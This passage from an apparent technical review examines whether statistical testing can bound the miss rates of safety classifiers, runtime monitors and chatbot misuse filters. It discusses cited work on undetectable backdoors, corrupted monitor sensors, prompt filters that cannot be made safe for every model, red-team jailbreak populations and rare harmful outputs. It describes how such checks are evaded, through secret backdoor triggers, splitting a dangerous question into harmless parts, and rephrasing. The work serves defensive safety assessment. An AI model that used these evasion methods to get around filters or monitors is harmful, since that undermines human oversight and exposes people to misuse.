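| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep an opponent's chance of success in 100 attempts to 1%, the miss rate has to be about 0.01%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 unsafe test cases without a miss.

Real attempts are not independent. If a filter misses 1% of subjects however people word their requests, then 99 out of 100 people who each want help with one subject will never get it, and the other will get it on the first try. But opponents can also learn from each refusal and share what they learn, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that people who mean no harm may discover and publish a way around a safeguard, which malicious users can then copy. The relevant number of attempts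 may therefore be the total made by all users.

### When safe and unsafe states look the same

An opponent who can corrupt a monitor's measurements may not need repeated attempts to defeat it. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a mobile network in which a learned program balances the load between cells. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified program if the load gets too close to a limit. Engineers can measure the rate of the monitor's random errors and use it to bound the risk. But many of the measurements come from handsets, and an opponent who controls enough of these channels can make an unsafe state produce exactly the same readings as a safe one. A monitor that reads only those channels has to treat both states alike, so it either misses the unsafe one or interrupts the safe one. Al-Eryani concludes that this failure has no error rate from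 which to derive a risk bound.

If an opponent has corrupted one of two sensors that measure the gap to the car in front, and one reads 30 metres while the other reads 5, the monitor can't determine which is correct. With three sensors, the two uncorrupted ones agree, so the monitor can use their reading. In general, to withstand q corrupted channels, the monitor must be able to determine the state from the channels that remain after any 2q are removed. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor to keep the system safe while intervening only when the state has left a set region. The proof of necessity assumes that the learned program can steer the system into the hidden unsafe state.

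In a simulated network of six cells, monitoring could tolerate one corrupted channel out of eight. When an opponent corrupted two, one monitor estimated the load deviation at below 0.1 and never intervened, while the true deviation rose to 52.9, against a limit of 1. Another monitor intervened whenever any state consistent with the readings was too close to the limit. This prevented misses and kept the deviation below 0.6, but the opponent could still cause false alarms at will.

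Two of the eight channels came from counters inside the base stations, which handsets could not falsify. Adding a third such counter let the monitor tolerate corruption of all six handset channels. These results come from a linear model of one small network, and the opponent knew the model exactly. When the opponent's knowledge was off by 1%, the attack became detectable in 92% of trials.

The overall miss rate has a bound if opponents' share of unsafe cases is limited. If they account for at most 1% of unsafe cases, they can raise the miss rate by at most one percentage point, even if they always succeed. However, opponents decide how often to attack, so past data can't guarantee that their share will stay that low.

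### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

An opponent may also have trained the classifier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest company. The paper proves that the company can hide a backdoor in the classifier. Anyone with the secret key can then change an application slightly and get whatever decision they want.

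One version of the theorem assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A dishonest trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient tester without the key can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. In another version, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even if the tester has all of the weights and training data. This version assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It covers a training method called random Fourier features, not neural networks in general.

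A backdoored alarm could catch all 299 unsafe cases in a test, and the resulting 1% bound on its miss rate could be correct, because ordinary cases almost never contain the secret change that triggers the backdoor. Red-teamers without the key would be no more likely to find that change.

The theorem limits worst-case certificates too. Suppose a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and an efficient verifier could certify them. The verifier could not certify a backdoored copy, because every input to that copy has a nearby change that alters the output. Running the verifier would therefore distinguish the two classifiers, so if the backdoor is undetectable, no such verifier can exist. But any certificate a verifier does produce is still valid. If it proves that no change of size r to an input alters the output, it also rules out any backdoor that works through changes of that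 size to that input.

Buyers can also demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, as long as they make sure that the company did not rig the random numbers it used. Randomized smoothing can neutralise a backdoor triggered by changes to the input that are much smaller than the added noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that a dishonest trainer can corrupt the answers for the entire neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that the smoothed answer is stable but wrong.

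The 2024 paper also shows how to remove some backdoors without finding them. For example, a program might add most pairs of numbers correctly but give wrong answers for a few chosen pairs. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u and have the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the results. The user repeats this several times and takes the most common answer. The trainer can't predict which sums the user will request, so errors planted for x and y have little effect. The paper extends this idea to models whose true labels nearly follow certain kinds of functions, including linear and polynomial ones. Labels such as "dangerous traffic" or "harmful request" seem unlikely to have such a simple form.

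An opponent who only supplies mislabelled training examples has less power than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if the backdoor enters only through those labels, a defender can recover the rule that triggers it by repeating the opponent's training procedure. The defender needs no more labelled examples than the opponent used, but does need examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get.

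### Models that no fast prompt filter can protect

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that screen prompts before they reach a language model, without access to the model's internal workings. Its main theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model, and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful outputs, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers.

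If a filter can't distinguish a source of harmful prompts from a source of innocent ones, it flags prompts from both at about the same rate, as it would if it assigned danger scores at random. If it flags 0.1% of the innocent prompts, it misses about 99.9% of the harmful ones.

Two other versions of the theorem also cover slower filters, including any that run in polynomial time. They assume one-way functions or public-key encryption instead of time-lock puzzles, but they only hold if the language model cooperates with the malicious users. Another theorem, which again assumes time-lock puzzles, shows that for some models and definitions of harm, no efficient filter that reads the model's outputs can recognise the harmful ones.

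These theorems show that no method of building fast prompt filters works for every language model. They do not show that any existing model is impossible to protect, and Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. They add that weaknesses that once looked artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts. This is a good reason to look for such weaknesses but not evidence that a particular chatbot has them. Ball and colleagues also note that people keep finding new ways around filters in practice.

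The main theorem does not rule out filters that use as much computation as the model or can examine its internal workings. Output filters can also work where harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that such filters fail for some models.

### Stepping outside the perturbation set

A worst-case certificate guarantees that no change in the perturbation set can make the alarm miss a given case, however many changes an opponent tries. However, the opponent can choose which case to start from. If a verifier can certify 80% of unsafe cases, the opponent may pick one of the other 20%. The robust miss rate therefore has the same limitation as the ordinary miss rate, because both describe cases drawn from the operating distribution.

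The opponent can also make a change that the certificate doesn't cover, such as rewording a request when the certificate allows only for replacing a few words. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the opponent exploits language models' tendency to conform to what others tell them, without changing the input, so defences against altered inputs can't detect the attack. Calibrating each group separately left three of four models below their coverage target, and another method seemed robust only because its prediction sets contained all four possible answers.

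Some guarantees do not require a perturbation set. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs requires a classifier that may abstain and has access to the unlabelled test inputs before classifying them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives such a guarantee for a classifier that makes few errors on the test inputs and rarely abstains on ordinary ones, even if the opponent knows everything about it and has unlimited computing power. An alarm could flag every abstention, so most strange inputs from an opponent would trigger the alarm.

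The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives an error rate of roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. An error rate of 1% then takes about 10,000 examples for each unit of d, and d can run into the millions for a large neural network. The error rate is also an average, so a rate of 1% still allows 100 misses in a batch of 10,000 inputs, and an opponent may need only one.

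### Sampling attackers instead of attacks

Defenders of probabilistic bounds can reply that opponents come from a population, even though they choose their inputs, so testers can sample people instead of requests. Suppose 59 people drawn at random from a population of attackers each spend 100 hours trying to defeat a filter, working separately, and all of them fail. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of that population would succeed in 100 hours. The calculation is the same as for a test with no misses, but here each person can use any skill they have and learn from every refusal.

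Clymer and colleagues take a similar approach in their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Their population is people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and red-team members try to get a chatbot to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each member gets fulfilled over time. This measures the effort needed to get past the safeguards, which is more useful than a miss rate when attackers keep trying.

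Such a bound applies only to the stated population, so it doesn't cover a well-funded group of experts. It is also weak if attackers share their methods. In a population of 100,000, a 5% limit allows 5,000 people to succeed, and one of them could publish a method that works for everyone.

### Limiting attempts and recalibrating

An operator can make repeated attempts less effective by closing an account after, for example, three flagged requests. If the miss rate is 1% and attempts are independent, an opponent has about a 3% chance of getting a request through before losing the account. The opponent needs about 33 accounts to reach a 63% chance, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new ones. Clymer and colleagues propose that a second team measure how long it takes to get around the identity checks, while members of the main red team keep their accounts but receive a time penalty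 for each ban.

Bans make false alarms more harmful to honest users. If the false alarm rate is 0.05%, errors are independent, and three flags lead to a ban, about 1.4% of honest users would lose their accounts within 1,000 requests. Limits on attempts fail if opponents have their own copy of the classifier, because they can test inputs on it unnoticed.

Another option is to recalibrate on attacked data. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* found that applying a suitable attack to the calibration data can keep coverage close to its target across a range of attack strengths. The builder therefore doesn't need to know the exact strength in advance, but an opponent can still switch to a different kind of attack.

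In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer updates the safeguards daily using newly discovered attacks and has a month to correct any dangerous rise in risk. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a method that gets around the safeguards for any request. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a month would be enough time. It would be too long if attackers could cause the harm within days, a problem they leave open.

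Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee even if an opponent chooses every case, but it needs to be told about its misses, and people who misuse a chatbot have no reason to report them. The guarantee also limits only the number of misses. With a 5% target, opponents may be able to choose which 5% of their requests get through, and could choose the most dangerous ones.

### Limiting what the opponent can do

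He and colleagues treat the opponent as a variable with limits. Engineers assume the worst behaviour from people who respond to the system, within the limits of domain knowledge, laws and regulations. In the earlier notation, the aim is to show that

largest value of E[f(s)] over all allowed opponents < θ

Assuming limits on the opponent suits a driver warning, because physics limits how hard another driver can brake. Laws are a weaker constraint, since someone who wants help with a weapon already intends to break them. The analysis excludes hardware attacks, malware and attacks over the web. The assumed limits work like a perturbation set, so the bound doesn't apply to an opponent who exceeds them.

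### Is the attack population adequate?

A bound estimated from test attackers is useful only if they are at least as capable as the attackers the classifier will face. To support this, Clymer and colleagues say the red team should be more skilled on average than the expected attackers, have at least the same resources and information, and receive large payments for success. Its members should not own shares in the company, because shareholders might be reluctant to find problems. The developer should not train the safeguards on the red team's requests, except through the same updates that it will use after release. But only expert judgement supports the claim that the harmful requests are representative.

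Predictions that could fail would be better evidence. Before release, the developer could state how many hours it expects attackers to need to evade the classifier, then offer a reward for evading it to outsiders who took no part in the tests. If the outsiders succeed much sooner than predicted, the red team was too weak. The developer could also test a prediction by holding out whole kinds of attack, as with cities or seasons.

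Testers can also estimate how often further attacks will be of a kind they have not yet seen. Suppose they sort 300 attacks into kinds and find 30 kinds that occur only once. Using the standard Good–Turing method, they would estimate that about 10% of further attacks from the same source will be of a new kind. This would be a warning that the population is incomplete, although a low figure would not rule out a new kind of attacker.

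Black-market prices provide another check. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers buy working attacks there if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If one is for sale at $5,000, a population whose members have up to $30,000 but can't buy attacks is too weak. A lack of reported misuse is poor evidence of safety, since successful attackers usually keep quiet. Even a highly skilled red team provides no evidence against a hidden backdoor, so an operator who bought the classifier also needs to know who trained it and how.

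## Can a very small miss probability be shown at all?

Showing with 99% confidence that a miss rate is below one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion unsafe cases without a miss. Aviation sets limits of this size, and *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes applying them to AI. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability, and the developer would use statistical tests to show that the system meets it. The paper's example is the camera of an automatic emergency brake, with a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour. It proposes calculating the number of samples in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives about 2 × 10^18 for a one-in-a-billion limit at 99% confidence.

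| Target miss rate | Cases without a miss, exact method | Time at 1,000 cases a second | Cases by Hoeffding's inequality | Time at 1,000 cases a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 4,603 | 5 seconds | 2.3 million | 38 minutes |
| 10^-6 | 4.6 million | 77 minutes | 2.3 × 10^12 | 73 years |
| 10^-9 | 4.6 billion | 53 days | 2.3 × 10^18 | 73 million years |

Nobody has 4.6 billion unsafe cases to test, although a computer could run a small classifier that many times. If a driver meets a dangerous moment once in 1,000 hours, collecting that many would take 4.6 trillion hours of driving. If the limit is instead 10^-9 unwarned dangers per hour, the classifier could miss one danger in a million, because dangers are rare. Showing that would take 4.6 million dangerous moments, or 4.6 billion hours of driving, which is as long as testing the whole system directly. Rarer dangers allow a higher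 miss rate but take proportionally longer to collect, so a builder saves time only by staging or simulating them.

### The case against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that testing cannot establish such low failure rates. One, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered software on which lives depend. Establishing a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour would take 4.6 billion hours of testing, or about 525,000 years. Even 10,000 machines running day and night would need more than 50 years.

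Butler and Finelli also argued that redundancy does not solve the problem. If two alarms each miss one danger in about 30,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same danger about once in a billion. Showing that each alarm has this individual miss rate takes only about 150,000 test dangers without a miss. But if the second alarm misses even 1% of the dangers that the first one misses, the joint rate is about 300 times higher. Testing the two alarms together to show that the joint rate is one in a billion again takes billions of cases.

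Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after watching a system work. Someone who starts with no particular view and sees the system run for ten years without a failure should give it only an even chance of lasting another ten. A test of practical length can justify belief in a failure rate of 10^-9 only for someone who was nearly convinced of it beforehand.

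Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, applied the arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles. The aviation limit of 10^-9 per hour is much stricter, since the human rate at 25 miles an hour is about 270 times that limit.

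None of this rules out smaller tests combined with other knowledge. Each way of doing so replaces the missing cases with an assumption.

### Fitting a bell curve

Levy and Perl's method assumes a shape for the distribution of scores. Their tool RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one image and records the highest score that the network gives to a wrong label on each copy. If these scores pass a test for normality, either directly or after a transformation, RoMA fits a bell curve to them and calculates the probability that a score exceeds a set limit. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. This margin must also be below 10^-9, which is why so many images are needed.

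On a bell curve, the probability of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 10^-9. The highest of 1,000 samples is usually only a little more than three above it, so RoMA has no data from the region whose probability it estimates. If the scores actually followed a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails, a normality test on a few hundred samples would often accept them as normal. But the chance of exceeding six standard deviations would be about 27,000 times what the bell curve implies.

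The evidence for RoMA comes from much more common failures. For language models reading text with typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, when the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. These are good estimates for failure rates around 6%, but errors of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points are at least a million times the aviation limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores are not normal. They present the brake as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to future work.

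Their certificate would also leave out some of the most important failures, because the procedure tests only images that the network classifies correctly. It does not count a pedestrian whom the network fails to detect in an unaltered image. The limit is also per hour, while the tools calculate a probability per image. At 30 images a second, a failure probability of 10^-9 per image could mean a failure probability of up to about one in 10,000 per hour.

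### Sampling where misses are likely

Importance sampling uses knowledge of where misses occur. Let P be the operating distribution of unsafe cases. The tester draws cases from another distribution, Q, under which misses are common, and corrects for this with the same kind of weights as weighted conformal prediction:

miss rate = average of [miss(x) × P(x)/Q(x)], with x drawn from Q

Here miss(x) is 1 if the classifier misses case x and 0 if it catches it.

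Suppose an alarm misses a dangerous moment only when heavy rain, a dirty lens and oncoming headlights coincide. If each occurs independently in 1% of dangerous moments, the miss rate is one in a million. The tester simulates dangerous moments in which each occurs half the time. About one in eight has all three, and the tester weights each of these misses by (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 × 10^-6. A test of 1,000 cases produces about 125 misses and an estimate of one in a million, with a standard error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 140 million cases for the same precision.

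Suppose the alarm also misses every dangerous moment involving a mirrored lorry, a case the tester has not thought of. These make up one in 100,000 dangerous moments, so the true miss rate is 11 in a million. A test of 1,000 simulated cases has only a 1% chance of including such a lorry, so the tester will almost certainly report one in a million. Statisticians call the method unbiased because its average over many tests is correct. Here the average is correct only because the few tests that include a lorry give estimates about 90 times too high.

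Every choice of Q has this problem unless we know something about the classifier. For any Q, we can collect the cases that Q undersamples most relative to P until their total probability under Q is 3/n. These cases make up at least 3/n of the cases in use, but a test of n draws from Q has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If they are the cases that the classifier misses, the test may find no misses. A guarantee that holds for every classifier therefore needs as many cases as plain testing does. Importance sampling gives an estimate of the miss rate, not a bound on it.

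### Reaching a rare miss in stages

Multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues used on image classifiers, does not require the tester to know in advance where the misses are. It breaks a small probability into larger ones. For an alarm with a threshold of 0.5,

Pr(score < 0.5) = Pr(score < 0.8) × Pr(score < 0.65, given score < 0.8) × Pr(score < 0.5, given score < 0.65)

If there are three factors of 1% each, the miss rate is their product, one in a million. The tester estimates the first factor from ordinary unsafe cases and each later one from randomly altered copies of the lowest-scoring cases. In the ideal case, nine stages of 1,000 samples, each keeping the lowest-scoring tenth, estimate a probability of 10^-9 with a standard error of about 28% of that value.

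However, errors accumulate across the stages. If every stage gives a factor 20% too low, the final estimate is about 7.5 times too low. The altered cases must also follow the operating distribution and remain unsafe, and someone must check that they are still unsafe. Finally, the score must fall gradually as cases get closer to a miss. An alarm with a planted backdoor may give high scores to every case except those with the secret change, so the intermediate stages would not lead towards those cases.

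### Rare outputs of language models

Most recent tests of these methods estimate how often a language model produces some rare output. A classifier's miss can also be a rare model behaviour, but none of the studies below measured a safety classifier's miss rate.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for estimating the probability that a model given random text would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. The models had one to four layers, and the selected tokens had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The models were small enough to run on 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain reference values, while each method could use only 65,536 runs. The reference values are still rough for the rarest tokens, because an output with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times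 in 4.3 billion inputs. A count of four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to two and a half times the measured rate.

Two versions of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, gave the best results. QLD was the next best. It splits the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so 65,536 samples yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simplest method, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. RoMA depends on a similar fit, but it tests for normality first.

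Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates to match known probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that nobody has these probabilities in practice, and repeats the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling then often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search had found no input that produced them. QLD estimated too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Its estimates were centred closer to the true values but scattered more widely from token to token. Some were far too low because the distribution fitted to the activations did not match the real one in the tails.

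They found that the ranking depends on how heavily each type of error is penalised. When they penalised high and low estimates about equally, splitting was best for two of the three models and nearly tied with QLD for the third. When they penalised low estimates more heavily, QLD was best. The second comparison is more relevant to an alarm, because overestimating the miss rate creates extra work, while underestimating it could put a dangerous alarm into use.

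### Rare answers to a single request

Later studies looked at whole answers, which vary because language models choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 answers per request, sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests.

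To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they altered each model's activations to make it more willing to cause harm. They then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about 10^-4.

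Some published estimates are much lower. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully was 5 × 10^-12. That estimate may be right, but nobody has confirmed it. The check used only 10,000 ordinary answers per request, and finding none harmful shows only that the probability is below about 3 × 10^-4. The estimate also applies to only one wording of the question. When another model rephrased it, the estimate rose to 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, rephrasing raised the estimate from zero to 14%.

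*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. The method pauses partway through generating a batch of answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. In one test, a small story-writing model had to continue a story about a girl and a cabinet, and the rare outcome was a toxic continuation. Plain sampling produced 13 toxic continuations in about a million attempts. Each method then had 14,336 samples per run. The first row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

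| Method | Mean estimate, per million | Standard deviation between runs, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 12.4 | 29 |
| Twisted SMC, an earlier method that learns where to sample | 13.7 | 43 |
| Angell and colleagues | 16.7 | 37 |
| Liu and colleagues, guided by activations, then toxicity | 12.5 | 21 |
| Liu and colleagues, guided by toxicity alone | 18.6 | 48 |

The fourth method is nearly right on average, but its standard deviation is larger than the probability it estimates. A developer who ran it once could easily get an answer several times too low or too high. It needs about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same spread, and the other methods have a wider spread than plain sampling would. They do have one advantage, since plain sampling would find no toxic stories in 84% of runs of this size.

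Liu and colleagues also changed the definition of toxicity after sampling, as a developer might after discovering a new kind of harm. When they broadened the definition and reused the samples, the two methods that target toxic answers gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on answers that were toxic under the original definition. The new method's estimates stayed within a few percent of the correct value in most versions.

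More computation can give better error estimates. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, generated a new ending, and accepted or rejected it by a rule that favoured difficult text. After correcting for this bias, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than they could have measured from 4.2 million ordinary stories, with a confidence interval for each. But doubling the length of the runs changed some of the smallest estimates by almost 100%, so they claim only that these are probably of the right order of magnitude. They add that the method needs a score that changes smoothly, as readability does. Many kinds of harm lack such a score because they either occur or do not.

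### Forecasting from the worst cases seen

Hydrologists use extreme value theory to predict floods higher than any on record by extrapolating from the largest ones observed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to chatbots in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They then forecast the highest such probability among the far larger number of requests the model will receive after release.

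Their method transforms p into a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assumes that, for the riskiest requests,

log(share of requests that score above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests start at p = 10^-6 and the riskiest 0.1% at p = 10^-4. The natural logarithm of p goes from −13.8 to −9.2, so its magnitude shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest one in 10,000 will start at p = 0.2% and the riskiest one in 100,000 at p = 1.7%.

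The method used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. On average, the forecasts for misuse were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. The method, which fits a curve to only the riskiest ten requests, underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A curve fitted to all the requests underestimated it 72% of the time, another sign that the middle of a distribution doesn't reliably predict its tail.

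A builder could apply the same method to an alarm by fitting a line to the lowest danger scores among the unsafe cases and extending it below the threshold. But the forecasts that Jones and colleagues tested reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the data, so forecasting a miss probability of 10^-9 within that range would still take about a million unsafe cases. Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests. The line would not account for a separate kind of unsafe case that was too rare to appear in the test.

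Angell and colleagues also predicted the risk of new requests from their own estimates. The predictions fitted well, but the test was too easy. The data consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, which they split at random, so nearly every "new" request reworded the same request as some of those used for the prediction.

### Adding what is known beforehand

Bayesian inference can combine test results with earlier evidence, such as a proof or the record of a similar system. It usually requires a full prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible miss rates, and few assessors could defend one in detail. In 2011, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a conservative version in which the assessor states only a limited belief about the miss rate. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that belief.

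Suppose an assessor believes with probability c that the alarm never misses. To judge whether the miss rate is at most p, the least favourable prior puts the remaining probability just above p, where a test is least likely to reveal the problem. After n unsafe cases without a miss,

confidence that the miss rate is at most p = c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n)

If the question is instead how likely the alarm is to miss the next unsafe case, the least favourable prior puts the remaining probability at a miss rate near 1/n. That rate is high enough to matter but low enough that the alarm has a good chance of passing the test.

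| Prior belief that the alarm never misses | Cases for 99% confidence in a miss rate of at most 10^-9 | Cases for a chance of at most 10^-9 of missing the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 billion | 280 million |
| 90% | 2.4 billion | 39 million |
| 95% | 1.7 billion | 19 million |
| 99% | none | 3.7 million |

Prior belief helps little with the first question unless it is almost as strong as the conclusion. It helps more with the second because a miss rate just above 10^-9 hardly changes the chance of missing the next case.

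The alarms described so far miss a few percent of dangers, so nobody could reasonably start out 90% sure that a typical learned alarm never misses. One miss during the test would also disprove that belief and remove its benefit. The assessor could instead start by believing that the miss rate is below one in ten billion, but would then need a reason to believe this that doesn't come from testing.

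### Proof without rare cases

Such a reason might come from a proof. If a verifier proves that an alarm flags every unsafe state in some region, the alarm's miss rate there is exactly zero, and nobody has to find a rare case to show it. Levy and Perl reject this approach because they consider it unworkable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. By 2022, programs in the verification competition had passed that limit by proving properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But those proofs covered only small changes to particular images, and verification can still take a lot of computation.

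The more serious obstacle is that a verifier needs a formal description of what is unsafe. For the aircraft networks, ranges of distance and speed provide that description, but nobody has a formula that picks out the images containing a pedestrian in danger. A builder can instead certify stored images one by one, but must then estimate how often new images would be certified, which brings back the sampling problem.

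Wu and Hilton's estimation methods also require a formally specified distribution of inputs and a precise test for the rare behaviour. They suggest that another language model could supply the test, for example by judging whether a piece of code has bugs. The definition would then be precise, but it would include the judging model's mistakes.

Even with a good description, the verifier may have a bug or the description may leave out some dangers. An assessor who is 99% sure that neither has happened can use the last row of the table, which puts the chance of missing the next unsafe case at 10^-9 after 3.7 million without a miss. These cases cannot come from a simulator built on the same description, because it would leave out the same dangers. A laboratory that can stage a danger every second could run all 3.7 million in about six weeks, but encountering them on the road, at one dangerous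 moment per 1,000 hours, would take 3.7 billion hours.

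## Does a bound on the classifier bound the harm?

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is unsafe. Its filter has a miss rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and the developer has established both with high confidence. On an average day, the filter misses one of the 100 unsafe requests and flags about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 500 is correct. The resulting harm depends on what people do with the flags and what the sender of the missed request does with the answer.

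### Reviewing the flags

At one minute per flag, checking all of a day's flags by hand would take about 835 hours, or 104 reviewers working eight hours each. Each reviewer would see about 480 flags per shift, of which about one would be a real case, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time.

Suppose reviewers have come to expect false alarms and wrongly clear one in ten of the unsafe requests they review. About ten more unsafe requests then get through each day, and the filter and reviewers together miss almost 11% of all unsafe requests. Improving the filter's miss rate from 1% to 0.1% would only lower the combined miss rate to about 10%.

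Write u for the share of requests that are unsafe, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then

share of flags that are right = u(1 − m) / (u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f)

For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of unsafe requests, which is one in 100,000 in this example. That is 500 times lower than the example's false alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues' filter flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, it would raise 5,000 flags a day in this example, and at most 100 of them could be correct.

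*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the lessons of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in software-controlled systems. One lesson is that operators' errors are a product of their work environment. If so, telling reviewers to concentrate will achieve little while 499 of every 500 flags are false. Dobbe also warns that human oversight can turn into rubber-stamping, and that front-line staff may then be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

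If the filter refuses requests automatically, the developer doesn't need reviewers, but 50,000 harmless requests a day go unanswered. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a related choice. To avoid delaying the release, Anthropic launched the model with a very broad biology classifier while it worked on a more precise one.

False alarms can do more damage than misses. Dobbe cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a system that classified people by risk wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt, and some had to sell their homes. A guarantee that the system missed few fraudsters would not have protected these families.

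The miss rate also counts every unsafe request equally. If the worst 1% of unsafe requests would cause 90% of the harm, a filter that misses exactly those meets a 1% limit but prevents only a tenth of the harm. Conformal risk control partly fixes this, since it works for any loss between 0 and 1. A developer could limit the average severity of what gets through by counting a missed request for nerve agent instructions as 1 and a missed insult as 0.001, though someone would have to justify those numbers.

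### From a flag to a prevented accident

Preventing harm requires a low miss rate, but also labels that cover the real danger, an alarm early enough to act on, and a response that works.

If "unsafe" is defined for a driver warning system only as another car coming too close, failing to warn about a pedestrian stepping into the road doesn't count as a miss. With a chatbot, someone can split a dangerous question into several harmless ones. Labellers who judge each request separately will mark them all safe, so the measured miss rate will stay low while the person collects the answers.

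An alarm may also come too late. If a driver needs a second and a half to react, a warning one second before a crash comes too late to prevent it, but a test that ignores reaction time would still count it as a catch. Feldman and colleagues calibrated their flight-test monitor to warn a quarter of a second before the danger, which is about as fast as anyone can react. If a chatbot's flagged answers wait six hours in a queue, the user has them for that long before a reviewer reads them.

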